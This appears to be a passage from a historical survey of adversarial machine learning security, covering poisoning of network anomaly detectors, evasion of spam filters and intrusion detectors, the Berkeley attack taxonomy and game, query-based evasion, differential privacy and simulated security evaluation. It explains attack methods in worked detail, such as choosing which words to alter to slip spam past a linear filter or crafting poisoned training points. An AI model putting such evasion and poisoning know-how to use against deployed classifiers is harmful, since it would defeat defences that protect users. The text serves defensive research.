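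Nelson describes tests with traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 144 flows between its nodes. The researchers trained the detectors on one week, with chaff on one flow at a time, and simulated floods on that flow throughout the next week. They chose the two weeks in which the original detector performed best. Without chaff, it missed 3.67% of the floods. An attacker who could see only the traffic where he injected chaff and who increased average traffic on the affected links by 10% raised the miss rate to 28%. An attacker who could see all traffic on the network, including future traffic, raised it to 38%.

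Attackers succeeded about half as often against ANTIDOTE at any level of chaff. On unpoisoned data, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than the original detector at distinguishing floods from normal traffic, as the general trade-off predicts, but it was better with as little as 5% chaff. Above 20% chaff, the original detector performed close to chance.

The gradual "boiling frog" attack gave a similar result. When the attacker increased traffic by 2% a week, he could hide more than half of his floods from the original detector after ten weeks, but fewer than a fifth from ANTIDOTE. At 5% or 15% a week, his success against ANTIDOTE rose for a few weeks and then fell, because the detector began to classify the added traffic as abnormal and exclude it from training. These tests used simulated traffic with stable patterns. The real traffic changed so much over six months that the original detector often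 performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack.

The attacker who could see the whole network did the most damage to the original detector and the least to ANTIDOTE. His chaff was close to optimal against PCA, and nobody had redesigned it for ANTIDOTE, so the test probably overstates ANTIDOTE's advantage over an attacker who knows which detector he faces. Nelson thought it unlikely that any poisoning could defeat ANTIDOTE completely, but he listed the worst possible attack on it as an open question.

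### Features that survive tampering

Robust statistics deals with bad training data, but an exploratory attacker leaves that data alone and can still remove the features that identify an example as malicious, as a spammer does by dropping the word "Viagra". *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) modified the support vector machine, a learner that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, to withstand such deletions. The modified learner is trained to minimise the loss that remains after an adversary deletes the most useful features from each example, up to a fixed number.

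Suppose two filters both give a spam message a score of 6 and block anything above 3. One filter gives all 6 points for a single word, while the other gives 1 point for each of six words. If the spammer deletes the two highest-scoring words, the first score falls to 0 and the second only to 4, so only the second filter still blocks the message. The two filters may do equally well on unaltered mail, so ordinary training does not particularly favour the second. The drawback of training for deletions is that the learner has to spread weight over weaker features, even if one feature is by far the best.

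A designer can also choose features that are harder to alter. Barreno and colleagues cite a spam filter by Sculley and colleagues (2006) that matches words inexactly, so it still recognises a word after a spammer has added, removed or replaced a few characters. They also stress that features should relate to the intrusion itself. Mahoney and Chan (2003) had found accidental differences between normal traffic and intrusions in a standard test dataset. A detector that relied on these differences could score well on that data, but an intruder elsewhere could evade it without disguising anything essential.

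### Randomness and false feedback

Wang, Parekh and Stolfo described the intrusion detector Anagram in 2006. It checks short sequences of bytes in network traffic, typically three to seven bytes long, so an intruder can't get past it just by matching the single-byte frequencies of normal traffic. Anagram also picks several random parts of each packet and tests them separately. To be safe, the intruder has to make every part that might be tested look normal, as well as the whole packet, which leaves less room for the harmful content.

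The random choice of parts is a better candidate for a secret key than the training set. Huang and colleagues considered such a secret potentially important, but only if it changes the classifier's decisions. If a learner starts from a random state but always ends up with the same classifier, that state is not a useful secret. In 2011 the group knew of no strong security guarantees from this kind of randomisation.

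Barreno and colleagues considered a simpler method in 2010, in which the classifier assigns each input a probability of being blocked and then blocks it at random with that probability. This makes each answer less informative to a probing attacker. But if a filter blocks one message with probability 70% and another with probability 30%, a spammer who sends 25 copies of each and goes by the majority has about a 98% chance, for each message, of correctly working out whether the filter is more likely to block it or let it through. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that the attacker can still get the same information with more work, and expected the defence to suit only a few situations. A spammer who simply wants some copies delivered needn't probe, since about 30% of the copies of the first message get through.

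Later research on image classifiers confirmed that making attacks more laborious is weak protection. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Attackers commonly find the best alteration by using the gradient, which indicates how the classifier's output changes with a small change to each feature. Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making the gradient hard to use, some through randomness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the gradient over many random draws, or approximated it where they could not compute it, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

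A defender can also limit the feedback an attacker receives. Barreno and colleagues mentioned the common measures of not returning bounced mail and not loading remote images, but they thought it impossible to remove every source of feedback. In some settings the defender might instead send false feedback to mislead the attacker about the filter. They reported no experiment, and an attacker who can check whether his message arrived would be hard to deceive.

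### Combining classifiers

The defences described above all require the designer to decide in advance which attack to prepare for. Barreno and colleagues suggested avoiding this choice by running several classifiers, called experts, and learning which to trust. One expert might be an ordinary spam filter, another a filter designed to work even when words are deleted, and a third a filter trained only on data that has passed RONI.

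In one standard version, all experts start with equal weight. For each message, the program picks an expert at random, in proportion to the weights, and uses its label. Once the true label is known, the program multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a fixed factor below 1. Experts that do badly under the current attack soon lose influence, and the designer can add a new expert when someone discovers a weakness that the existing ones all share.

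The measure of success is regret, the number of errors the combination makes minus the number made by the best single expert over the same period. With M experts, K messages and a suitable factor, the expected regret is at most

√(K ln M / 2).

With 10 experts, the bound is about 107 errors for 10,000 messages (1.1%) and about 1,073 for a million (0.1%). It does not assume stationarity and holds even if an attacker chooses every message. Combining an ordinary filter with a robust one also reduces the trade-off between worst-case and average performance, because in the long run the combination will do almost as well as whichever filter better suits the mail that arrives.

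The regret bound only limits how much worse the combination does than its best single expert. If an attack fools all the experts, the combination can have no regret and still be useless. The program must also learn the true label of each message, but users may never look at the messages it blocked. Regret also counts every message equally, as does accuracy on RONI's test, so blocking an important bid that a firm was waiting for adds only one error to the total.

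## Attacker models, the learning game and privacy violations, 2010 to 2011

Along with their 2010 taxonomy, Barreno and colleagues published a game between a defender and an attacker. Its cost function, C(x, f(x), y), assigns a number to each combination of an input x, the label f(x) that the classifier gives it and its true label y, so some errors can count more than others. Blocking an important bid might be assigned 1,000 because the firm could lose a contract, while blocking a newsletter, which does little harm, might be assigned 1. In 2011, Huang and colleagues used a version of the same game, described more precisely what the attacker can change and what he knows, and added loss of privacy as a third kind of security violation.

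### The moves of the game

The game runs as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures, A_T for corrupting the training data and A_E for corrupting the inputs that arrive afterwards.
3. The learner receives a training set X, shaped by A_T, and produces the classifier f = H(X).
4. A_E, which may use whatever the attacker knows about X and f, shapes a set E of new inputs.
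5. The classifier labels the inputs in E, and the total cost is Σ C(x, f(x), y), where the sum runs over all pairs (x, y) in E.

The influence axis of the taxonomy determines which moves the attacker has. In an exploratory attack, he chooses only the procedure A_E and cannot change the source of the training set. In a causative attack he has both procedures, although he may not need both. The sender of a dictionary attack, for example, corrupts the training data but has no control over the legitimate messages that the filter later blocks. The game also covers probing, because A_E can be a program that queries the classifier and uses the answers.

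The other two axes determine the cost function. An integrity attack assigns high costs to false negatives, and an availability attack assigns them to false positives. In a targeted attack, only a few inputs have a high cost, such as the one bid that a competitor wants to block, while an indiscriminate attack spreads the cost over many inputs.

The defender moves first, so the attacker can adapt to the learning algorithm and sometimes to the finished classifier. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed the opposite order in 2004, in which the attacker responds to an old filter that the defender has already replaced. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that if the attacker leaves his messages unaltered, a filter prepared for one particular response mislabels some that an ordinary filter would have labelled correctly.

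### A worm attack in the language of the game

The red herring attack on Polygraph illustrates how H, A_T and f interact. Here H is the learner whose signatures require every feature shared by all training copies of a worm. Suppose the worm needs a certain byte sequence to work. The attacker uses A_T to add two harmless features to every copy that the learner will see, so f flags only traffic that contains the byte sequence and both added features.

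The attacker then uses A_E to send 1,000 copies without the two harmless features. The learner labels each copy 0, although its true label is 1. If the cost function assigns 1 to a missed worm and 0 to every other outcome, the total cost is 1,000. Without A_T, the learner would have required only the essential sequence, and the total cost would have been 0. If the attacker cared only about a single server, the cost function would count only the copies sent to that server, and the attack would be targeted.

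### What the cost function simplifies

For ease of exposition, Barreno and colleagues assumed that every cost to the defender brings the attacker a similar benefit, but they said their arguments extend easily to other costs. Spam requires such an extension because a spammer who weakens his sales pitch to get past a filter annoys the user about as much as before but sells less.

Adding up the cost of each input is also a poor measure for some attackers. An intruder with five exploits may need only one to work, but the sum counts every success. When a filter blocks legitimate mail, the first few lost messages may do little harm, until the user loses patience and switches the filter off.

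The game allows only two labels, although SpamBayes has three. Barreno and colleagues argued that most systems make a single basic distinction, and they grouped "unsure" messages with legitimate mail because the user will see both. This choice can change experimental results considerably. For example, the focused attack with half the words guessed succeeded 23% of the time under the two-label rule, but about 94% of the time if "unsure" counts as an error.

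The cost function also depends on the true label of every input. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the defender can obtain these labels, for example by having people sort a training set or by observing what an input does to a test system. This assumption is reasonable for a worm that takes over a test machine but weaker for e-mail, since people disagree about whether a newsletter is spam and seldom look at what their filter has blocked. A defender can therefore calculate the cost of a simulated attack on labelled mail, but often not the cost of a real one.

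### Adding data and altering data

The rules of the game do not limit what A_T and A_E may do. Nelson set out two ways of limiting the attacker in his 2010 dissertation, and Huang and colleagues repeated them a year later. In the insertion model, the attacker adds a small number of data points of any kind he likes. In the alteration model, he can change any or all of the existing points, but only by a limited amount. The strength of an attack is the number of added points in the first model and the size of the changes in the second.

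The insertion model suits a spam filter because a spammer writes whole messages but cannot edit other people's. SpamBayes ignores how often a word occurs in a message, so a few attack messages cannot do much damage by repeating a few words. But one message can contain any number of different words, which makes the dictionary attack possible. Any particular rare word is unlikely to occur in the next legitimate message, but several probably will because there are so many rare words.

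The network detector needs the alteration model because each of its data points records the traffic on every link during one period. A detector that took a measurement every ten minutes would collect 1,008 data points in a week, however much traffic the attacker sent. He can change data points but not add them, and every point he changes also includes other people's traffic.

The detector has only 54 features, one for each link, but each can take a wide range of values. An attacker can therefore do damage by changing a few features a lot, whereas someone attacking a spam filter has to change many features slightly. Huang and colleagues let their attacker add traffic up to the capacity of the links, but not delay or discard other people's traffic or falsify the measurements.

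The choice of attacker model can affect which defence looks safe. In the earlier example of a link that carried 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 units of traffic on five days, raising the highest value moved the mean but not the median. An attacker who can instead add 3 units in total, on any days he chooses, could add 1 to the 11 and 2 to one of the 10s, making the values 9, 10, 12, 12 and 12. The median then rises from 10 to 12, but the mean rises only from 10.4 to 11. The median is more vulnerable here because the attacker has to move only the values near the middle.

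An attacker may also be limited to one class of data. The Berkeley group generally assumed an outsider who can create or change only harmful inputs, and left insiders who tamper with benign ones to future work. Who counts as an insider depends on the system. A small organisation can trust its staff not to mislabel mail on purpose, but Huang and colleagues noted that a webmail service may have many malicious users who do so.

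### What the attacker knows

Huang and colleagues distinguished between what an attacker knows about the algorithm, the features and the data, which a designer can keep secret to different degrees. They advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Features built for a single system might stay secret, but many tasks have standard ones, such as the individual words of an e-mail. An attacker may also be able to approximate unusual features with simpler ones. Data is often easier to protect because many organisations already guard their users' data for other reasons. An attacker still knows which messages he has sent, and may know roughly what other people's messages look like.

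The attacks on SpamBayes required different amounts of knowledge about the data. For the dictionary attack, the attacker had to know the victim's language, and for the focused attack, part of a particular message. The group tested three attackers against the network detector. One was uninformed and added chaff at random, and the other two, described earlier, saw the traffic on one link or on the whole network. The last of these also saw future traffic, which no real attacker could do, but the group wanted to find the limits of the attack. In the tests with 10% extra traffic, the attacker who saw one link achieved about 70% of the increase in missed floods that the attacker with complete knowledge did.

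An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly. Huang and colleagues warned that assuming an attacker knows this much may make a system look weaker than it is. Researchers at the University of Cagliari later based a method of security evaluation on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

### Searching for an input that gets through

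An attacker who starts out knowing little about a classifier can learn by querying it. Lowd and Meek had shown how to evade a linear classifier this way while changing the input little more than necessary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the accepted ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Linear classifiers meet this condition, as does the sphere detector, which accepts everything inside a ball.

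The attacker again starts with one input that the classifier accepts and an ideal one that it blocks. His cost is the sum of his changes to the ideal input, with a weight for each feature. He can send any combination of feature values, and the classifier does not change.

In a simple example, a classifier has two features and blocks a convex region of inputs. The attacker's ideal input is (0, 0), and each unit of change to either feature adds 1 to the cost. To find out whether any input with a cost of at most 4 gets through, the attacker needs to test only (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), the corners of a diamond that contains all such inputs. If the classifier blocks all four, it must block the whole diamond, because the blocked region is convex. The input (2, 2), for instance, lies halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4). If one corner gets through, the attacker has an evasion with a cost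 of 4 and can try a smaller diamond.

With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which differs from the ideal input in a single feature. The attacker tracks the highest cost he knows to be too low and the lowest he knows to be enough, and in each round he tests their geometric mean. If there are 100 features and he knows the lowest possible cost is between 1 and 64, he first tests a cost of 8. After six rounds and at most 1,200 queries, he has an evasion whose cost is at most 10% above the minimum. A refined version uses fewer queries when many rounds are needed, and solves the linear case with fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

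Testing corners is not enough if the accepted region is convex. A sphere detector that accepts everything within 2 units of (3, 3) blocks all four corners in the example but accepts (2, 2), which also costs 4. For such classifiers, Nelson and colleagues gave a randomised method whose number of queries also grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Neither method reconstructs the classifier's boundary. In a longer version of the paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), the group noted that learning a general convex region can take exponentially many queries. The attacker needs only one good input, so he can leave most of the boundary unlearned. Making the boundary too complicated to copy therefore gives a defender little security by itself.

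The result depends on how the attacker measures his changes. For example, the methods are generally inefficient if the blocked region is convex and he measures his changes by straight-line distance. According to Huang and colleagues, no other query-based method is efficient in the cases where these fail.

Huang and colleagues also explained why the theory is a poor guide to the effort a real attacker needs. A spammer has to send e-mails, and some combinations of feature values correspond to no possible e-mail. For a filter with 100,000 features, the method in the example could take 1.2 million queries. Nelson and colleagues added that queries chosen around the ideal input make the attacker's intentions easier to guess. But a real spammer does not need the best possible evasion and can stop at the first message that passes the filter and still sells his product. Huang and colleagues therefore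 suggested studying how much an attacker can improve his evasion with a fixed number of queries. They knew of no proven defence against evasion.

### Privacy as a third violation

A classifier's answers can also reveal something about the people whose data trained it. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010 that how a spam filter treats certain words may reveal the contents or senders of its user's mail. They proposed research into measuring such leaks, but noted that counting the leaked bits would not be enough, since exposing a nine-digit American social security number does much more damage than exposing a nine-digit extended postal code.

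In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third value on the violation axis. They discussed it in a separate part of the paper because they considered it qualitatively different from the other two. In the game, integrity and availability violations usually increase the total cost through wrong labels. The cost function has no term for what the attacker learns, so a classifier that labels every input correctly has a cost of 0 even if it reveals that a certain patient's letter was in its training set.

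The influence axis still applies to privacy attacks. In an exploratory attack, the attacker probes a classifier or studies a published one. In a causative attack, he supplies part of the training data to try to make the learner reveal something about the rest. Huang and colleagues did not apply the specificity axis to privacy, although an attacker might well want information about one particular person or about anyone.

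### Differential privacy

As a standard of protection, Huang and colleagues described differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork had introduced in 2006. It applies to any procedure M that computes something from a database D and publishes the result. For a learner, the database is the training set and the result may be the classifier itself. M is ε-differentially private if

log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

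for every result t and every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single row. The probabilities come from randomness in M, since the databases themselves are fixed.

If ε is 0.1, no result is more than about 1.105 times as likely with one database as with the other. Suppose an attacker thinks a certain row is equally likely to contain either of two patients' records. After seeing one result, he can be at most 52.5% sure which it is. After ten results, he might be as much as 73% sure.

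The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose a hospital publishes the share of its 1,000 patients who have a certain disease. Changing one patient's record changes the share by at most 0.001. The hospital can add Laplace noise with an average size of 0.001/ε, which is 0.01 if ε is 0.1. With 10,000 patients, a tenth of that noise gives the same protection. Members of the Berkeley group had applied this method to support vector machines by adding noise to the weights of the learned classifier. Chaudhuri and colleagues instead added a random term to the criterion that the learner minimises.

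Huang and colleagues tested the definition against a hypothetical attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every row of the database except one. He simulates M's results for each possible value of the missing row, then queries the real M repeatedly and picks the value whose simulated results are most similar to the real ones. If ε is small enough and the number of queries is limited, the simulated results are too similar for him to tell which value is correct, even if he wrote all the other rows himself.

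Differential privacy protects one row of data even if the attacker controls all the others, a much larger share than research on poisoning usually assumes. It protects only that row, and a classifier trained on the attacker's data may still be useless. Huang and colleagues wrote that such an attacker cannot learn anything more about the row, which is slightly too strong because the definition allows each result to reveal a little. Still, randomness gave a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which it had seldom done against integrity or availability violations.

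The noise that protects privacy also makes a classifier less accurate. The group judged its private support vector machine by how closely the decisions matched those of an ordinary one, and proved that no differentially private version can combine very strong privacy with a very close match. Dinur and Nissim had found a related limit in 2003 for databases that hold one yes-or-no entry for each of n people. An attacker can ask how many people in any subset he chooses have a "yes". If the noise in the answers is much smaller than √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people, he can reconstruct almost the entire database.

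## Security evaluation by simulated attack, 2009 to 2014

A designer can use the taxonomy to identify the kind of attack a spam filter faces. To choose between two filters that face the same kind of attack, the designer also needs to know how much worse each one performs as the attack grows stronger. From about 2009, researchers in Germany and Italy developed two ways to assess this before a classifier goes into use. They either calculated the most harm an attacker could do within stated limits or simulated attacks and measured the results.

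### Calculating the worst case

Laskov and Kloft (2009) proposed the calculation in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* and applied it to the sphere detector. Kloft and Laskov later set out the calculation's four steps.

1. Describe how the learner works, what the attacker wants, what he knows and which data he can change. Against the sphere detector, for instance, he can add points but not alter existing ones.
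2. State the limits on the attacker, such as the share of traffic he controls or the false positive rate at which the operator would stop the updates.
3. Find the best attack within these limits, either by proof or with a computer.
4. Calculate how much this attack achieves. The answer may be its probability of success, the number of points it takes or, for the sphere, how far the centre moves.

If the third step succeeds, the fourth gives a guarantee, such as a limit on how far an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre. The third step can be difficult even for a sphere. Kloft and Laskov could not analyse a whole sequence of attack points when the detector discards the old point most similar to each new one, so they had a program repeatedly find the best next point. Choosing the best point each time may not produce the best sequence, so for this detector they measured how far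 one good attack moves the centre, which is not a limit on all attacks.

Kloft and Laskov also used the steps to identify gaps in earlier work. They noted that Dalvi and colleagues had defined both sides' costs and worked out the attacker's best response, but had explored limits on the attacker only in experiments and had not calculated the attacker's gain.

They considered this kind of theory indispensable because they believed experiments cannot establish that a system is secure. An experiment measures what happens on average, but security also depends on what could happen. They did not expect a single answer to whether machine learning is secure, and argued that a useful analysis must address specific attacks on specific algorithms.

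### Reactive and proactive arms races

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli of the University of Cagliari pointed out that a full mathematical model of a real application and its attackers may be very difficult to develop. They instead offered a general method of simulation, which drew on their papers of 2010 and 2011.

Designers usually test a classifier by splitting their data into training and test sets, often repeating the split and averaging the results. Both sets come from the same source, so the test relies on the stationarity assumption. The results predict how well the classifier will perform if nobody reacts to it.

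Biggio and colleagues described the usual contest between attackers and designers as a reactive arms race. An attacker studies the classifier and finds a way past it. The designer examines the new attacks, then retrains the classifier on them or adds features that can detect them, and the attacker starts again. This cycle has made spam and malicious software much more varied and sophisticated.

In a proactive arms race, the designer simulates attacks on the classifier before releasing it. He chooses the attacks he considers most relevant, measures their effects and repairs the classifier where necessary. Real attackers then need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness, so the designer should have to intervene less often. Biggio and colleagues expected this to slow the reactive arms race but did not claim it would end the race.

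### Describing the attacker

To simulate an attacker, the designer first specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker acts rationally, so his best strategy follows from these three.

Part of this description comes from the Berkeley taxonomy. The attacker's goal combines the security violation and the specificity of the attack, and is expressed as a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. His capability includes his influence on training, the number of examples he controls in each class, any change he can make to the proportions of the classes, and the features he can alter, which together cover both the insertion and the alteration model. His knowledge may include the training data, the features and the algorithm, as in Huang and colleagues' account, as well as the trained classifier's parameters and any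 feedback from it.

Biggio and colleagues worked through three examples.

| | Spam filter | Fingerprint and face check | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class of attack** | Exploratory, indiscriminate, integrity | Exploratory, targeted, integrity | Causative, indiscriminate, integrity |
| **Goal** | Get as much spam through as possible | Pass as one chosen user | Get as many intrusions through as possible |
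| **Knowledge** | The features and the weight of each word | The user's identity and which traits the system checks | The features and the type of learner |
| **Capability** | Change a limited number of words in each spam message | Fake one of the two traits | Add packets to the training data, up to half of the total |
| **Strategy** | Change the words that matter most to the filter | Present a perfect copy of that trait | Add packets that resemble the planned intrusions |

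All three example attacks are integrity violations. The method also allows for attacks on availability, which the Berkeley group had studied in SpamBayes.

The best attack on a linear spam filter is easy to work out. Suppose a filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and accepts the message if the total is below 0. "Viagra" has a weight of 3, "free" 1, "invoice" −0.5 and "meeting" −2. A message with "Viagra" and "free" scores 4. If the spammer can change only one word, he disguises "Viagra", but the score is still 1 and the filter blocks the message. If he can change two, he also adds "meeting", and the message passes with a score of −1. In general, he goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring the sign, and makes every change that lowers the score until he reaches his limit.

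### Building data sets under attack

The designer next needs training and test sets like those the classifier would encounter during the attack. Biggio and colleagues treat each class of data as a mixture of examples that the attacker has manipulated and examples that he has left alone. If he controls a share s of class y, the probability of an input x in that class is

P(x | y) = s · P(x | y, manipulated) + (1 − s) · P(x | y, untouched).

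Examples the attacker has not manipulated still follow the same distribution as before, so the designer can take them from ordinary data. For manipulated examples, the designer needs either a formula for their distribution or a set of simulated attacks.

A program then builds each set one example at a time. It picks a class at random according to the proportions expected under attack, decides at random whether the attacker has manipulated the example, and draws an example of that kind. If half of all mail is spam and the attacker alters 40% of the spam, a test set of 1,000 messages will contain, on average, 500 legitimate messages, 300 unaltered spam messages and 200 altered ones.

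The designer builds the training set and the test set separately, because an exploratory attack changes only the test set and a causative attack may change only the training set. In some poisoning attacks, such as the one on the sphere detector, each attack example depends on the examples already in the training set, so the program generates the untouched examples first and then adds the attack examples one by one.

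The designer repeats the evaluation with increasingly strong attacks and plots the classifier's performance against attack strength. An ordinary test gives only the first point of the resulting curve, where the strength is zero.

In the spam example, Biggio and colleagues compared eight filters, using two learning methods with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They trained the filters on 10,000 messages and tested them on the next 10,000 to arrive. They scored each filter with a measure equivalent to the share of spam it caught, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Without an attack, all eight did about equally well. As the spammer changed more words, their scores diverged, and the filter that combined 20,000 words with logistic regression, a common method for linear classifiers, stayed clearly ahead. Every filter failed completely once the spammer could change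 between 30 and 50 words per message.

### A ranking that changes under attack

In the spam example, security evaluation could decide between classifiers that did equally well in the ordinary test. In the intrusion detection example, the classifier that did better in the ordinary test did worse under attack.

The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns from normal traffic alone and flags traffic that looks different. It represented each network packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in it. The designer had to choose a setting called γ, which controls how quickly a training packet's influence fades with distance. A large γ limits that influence to very similar packets, while a small γ spreads it further and produces a smoother model of normal traffic.

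Biggio and colleagues compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 0.01. They trained the detector on the first 20,000 packets from one day of a web server's traffic. The test set contained the first 20,000 packets from the next day and 205 packets from intrusions.

The simulated attacker poisoned the training data with packets that had the same byte frequencies as the intrusions. Such packets can be harmless, because shuffling an intrusion's bytes disables it and the detector ignores byte order. Harmless packets are more likely to stay in the training set, since a designer would discard traffic collected while the system was malfunctioning. Biggio and colleagues copied the frequencies directly into the training data instead of constructing real packets.

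Without an attack, the detector with γ = 0.5 did slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01. With about 1% of poisoned data, it already did worse. The detector with γ = 0.01 did almost as well as it had without an attack until the poisoned share exceeded 30%, and even then its performance declined very slowly. A share of 1% means about 200 poisoned packets added to the 20,000 normal ones, and 30% means about 8,600.

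With a large γ, the detector forms a small peak of acceptance around every training packet, including the poisoned ones, and the intrusions fall within those peaks. A small γ makes the acceptance function smoother, so a few unusual packets hardly affect it. This supports the Berkeley group's 2006 suggestion that smoother classifiers would be harder to poison, at least for this learner and this attack.

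Biggio and colleagues recommended γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker could not realistically supply more than 1% of the training data. They chose the two values of γ to make the point clearly, so the experiment shows that a ranking can reverse but not how often this happens. The poisoned packets also matched the intrusions in the test set. That is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who knows what he plans to send, but a less prepared attacker would do less damage.

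### Searching for the worst training example

In these examples, Biggio and colleagues could write down the attack directly. Finding the single training example that would most damage an ordinary two-class support vector machine is harder. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used a program to search for it.

The program copies a genuine example and gives the copy the wrong label. It then changes the copy in small steps, each following the gradient of the classifier's loss on separate validation data, which is the direction that increases the loss fastest. This gradient is difficult to calculate because changing a training example also changes the classifier, and retraining the classifier for every possible change would take too long.

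Biggio, Nelson and Laskov avoided this by using a property of the support vector machine. Its boundary depends only on the training examples that lie on the edge of the margin between the classes or on the wrong side of that edge. As long as a small change to the attack example leaves this set the same, the boundary moves smoothly, and a formula gives the change. The program changes the attack example slightly, updates the classifier and recalculates the gradient, and it repeats these steps until the loss hardly rises any more.

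They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier had to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0, using the brightness of the 784 pixels in each image as its features. It learned from 100 images, and the attacker used another 500 to measure the loss. The final test used about 2,000 images of each digit.

In the example runs, a single added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. An image that was only mislabelled did considerably less damage than the one the program eventually found. The program had made the mislabelled digit look more like the digit on its label. For instance, a 7 labelled as a 1 acquired a straighter lower part.

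One image in 101 is just under 1% of the training data, so the effect is large relative to the attacker's share. But the training set was very small, and the same image would probably matter less among 10,000 others. When Biggio, Nelson and Laskov added more attack images and averaged over many random training sets, the error rose steadily with the attacker's share, though individual results varied a lot.

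The attacker in this experiment knows the entire training set. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov admitted that this is generally unrealistic, but suggested that a real attacker could use similar data of his own, and regarded their analysis as a worst case. They also assumed that the attacker controls the labels, which a spammer usually does not, and called this assumption an important practical limitation.

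The experiment assumes the worst case only about the attacker's knowledge and control. The program finds an example that no small change would make more harmful, but a very different example might do more damage. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the damage such an attacker could do, whereas Laskov and Kloft's calculation gives an upper bound. A large rise in error proves that a classifier is vulnerable, but a small rise may only mean that the search missed more harmful examples.

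### What a simulation can miss

The same limitation applies to any security evaluation by simulation, because a classifier that does well has withstood only the attacks that the designer thought of and carried out competently. Nelson and his fellow students had not thought of malicious training data when they built their virus detector, so they would have had no reason to simulate that attack.

Biggio and colleagues accepted that nobody can predict the number or kinds of attacks a classifier will face, and saw this as a reason to simulate a range of scenarios. Their description of the attacker can help a designer think of more scenarios. To use it, the designer has to decide whether the attacker can influence the training data, a possibility that Nelson's group overlooked. However, Biggio and colleagues conceded that their method gives only high-level guidelines and that results depend on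 the data used.

A simulated attack may also be of the right kind but poorly suited to the classifier. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. The spammer's attack in Biggio and colleagues' example was adaptive, because he knew the weight of every word and chose different changes for each filter. The attacker of the intrusion detector knew only the features and the type of learner, and used the same strategy against both settings of γ. The good result for γ = 0.01 is therefore weak evidence about how the detector would perform against an attacker who knows that setting and designs his packets for it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later succeeded against defences for image classifiers by designing attacks for each defence, which suggests how much adaptation can matter.

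Simulations can also exaggerate a danger. The system in the biometric example combined a fingerprint score and a face score to decide whether to accept a user, and many people believed that an impostor would have to fake both traits. Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. When they assumed that impostors had a perfect copy of the user's face, the share of impostors accepted rose to 10%. It rose to about 70% when they assumed a perfect copy of the fingerprint instead.

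Biggio and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing the impostor's score for one trait with a score from the genuine user, without making any fake faces or fingers. This assumes that the fake is as convincing as the real trait, which they acknowledged might be too pessimistic. In their results, the combined system offers little protection against an impostor with a very good fake, but a designer would need tests with physical fakes to estimate the actual risk.

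### The case for reacting

Simulating attacks takes effort, and some of those attacks may never occur. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) questioned the common belief that preparing in advance is always better. They studied how a company should divide its security budget, not how to train a classifier, but their argument bears on the choice between the two arms races.

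In their model, an attacker moves through a system step by step, for instance from the internet to a web server and from there to a database. He gains a reward for each part he reaches. The defender has a fixed budget and spreads it over the possible steps. Spending more on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker, though less so if the step is hard to defend. With d(e) for the money spent on step e and w(e) for the difficulty of defending it, an attack costs

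Σ d(e)/w(e), where the sum runs over all the steps the attacker takes.

If the defender spends 6 units on a step with a difficulty of 2, taking that step costs the attacker 3 units. The attacker's return is his total reward divided by his total cost. The defender wants to keep this return as low as possible, so that the attacker gives up or goes elsewhere.

Barth and colleagues illustrated the problem with a web server in front of a database. The best fixed defence spends half the budget on each and limits the attacker's return to 1. If the defender spends everything on the web server, the attacker can go on to the database and get a return of 5. If the defender spends everything on the database, attacking the web server costs nothing, so the return has no limit.

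A proactive defender in the model knows the whole system and commits to one division of the budget. A reactive defender starts knowing nothing and learns of a step only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, he moves some of his budget to the steps that the attacker used, with more going to those that are easier to defend. He changes the weights by repeated multiplication, as in the Berkeley group's scheme for combining spam filters, so older attacks still count and he does not spend his whole budget on stopping the latest one.

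Barth and colleagues proved that, for any positive ε, if the game lasts long enough, the attacker's return against this reactive defender is at most 1 + ε times his return against the best fixed proactive defence. The number of rounds required grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. The attacker knows the defender's strategy and need not act rationally, so the result also covers an attacker who makes decoy attacks to draw the budget away from his real target. A similar result holds if the proactive defender may revise his plan a fixed number of times. The reactive defender does not need to know what the attacker wants and spends nothing on attack steps that nobody uses.

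The result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can reallocate the budget without loss. An email provider may meet both conditions if its filter occasionally lets spam through and is cheap to retrain. A system that controls access to a laboratory may not, because one impostor could do irreparable damage. Barth and colleagues also thought that simply repairing whatever the last attacker exploited was most likely ineffective.

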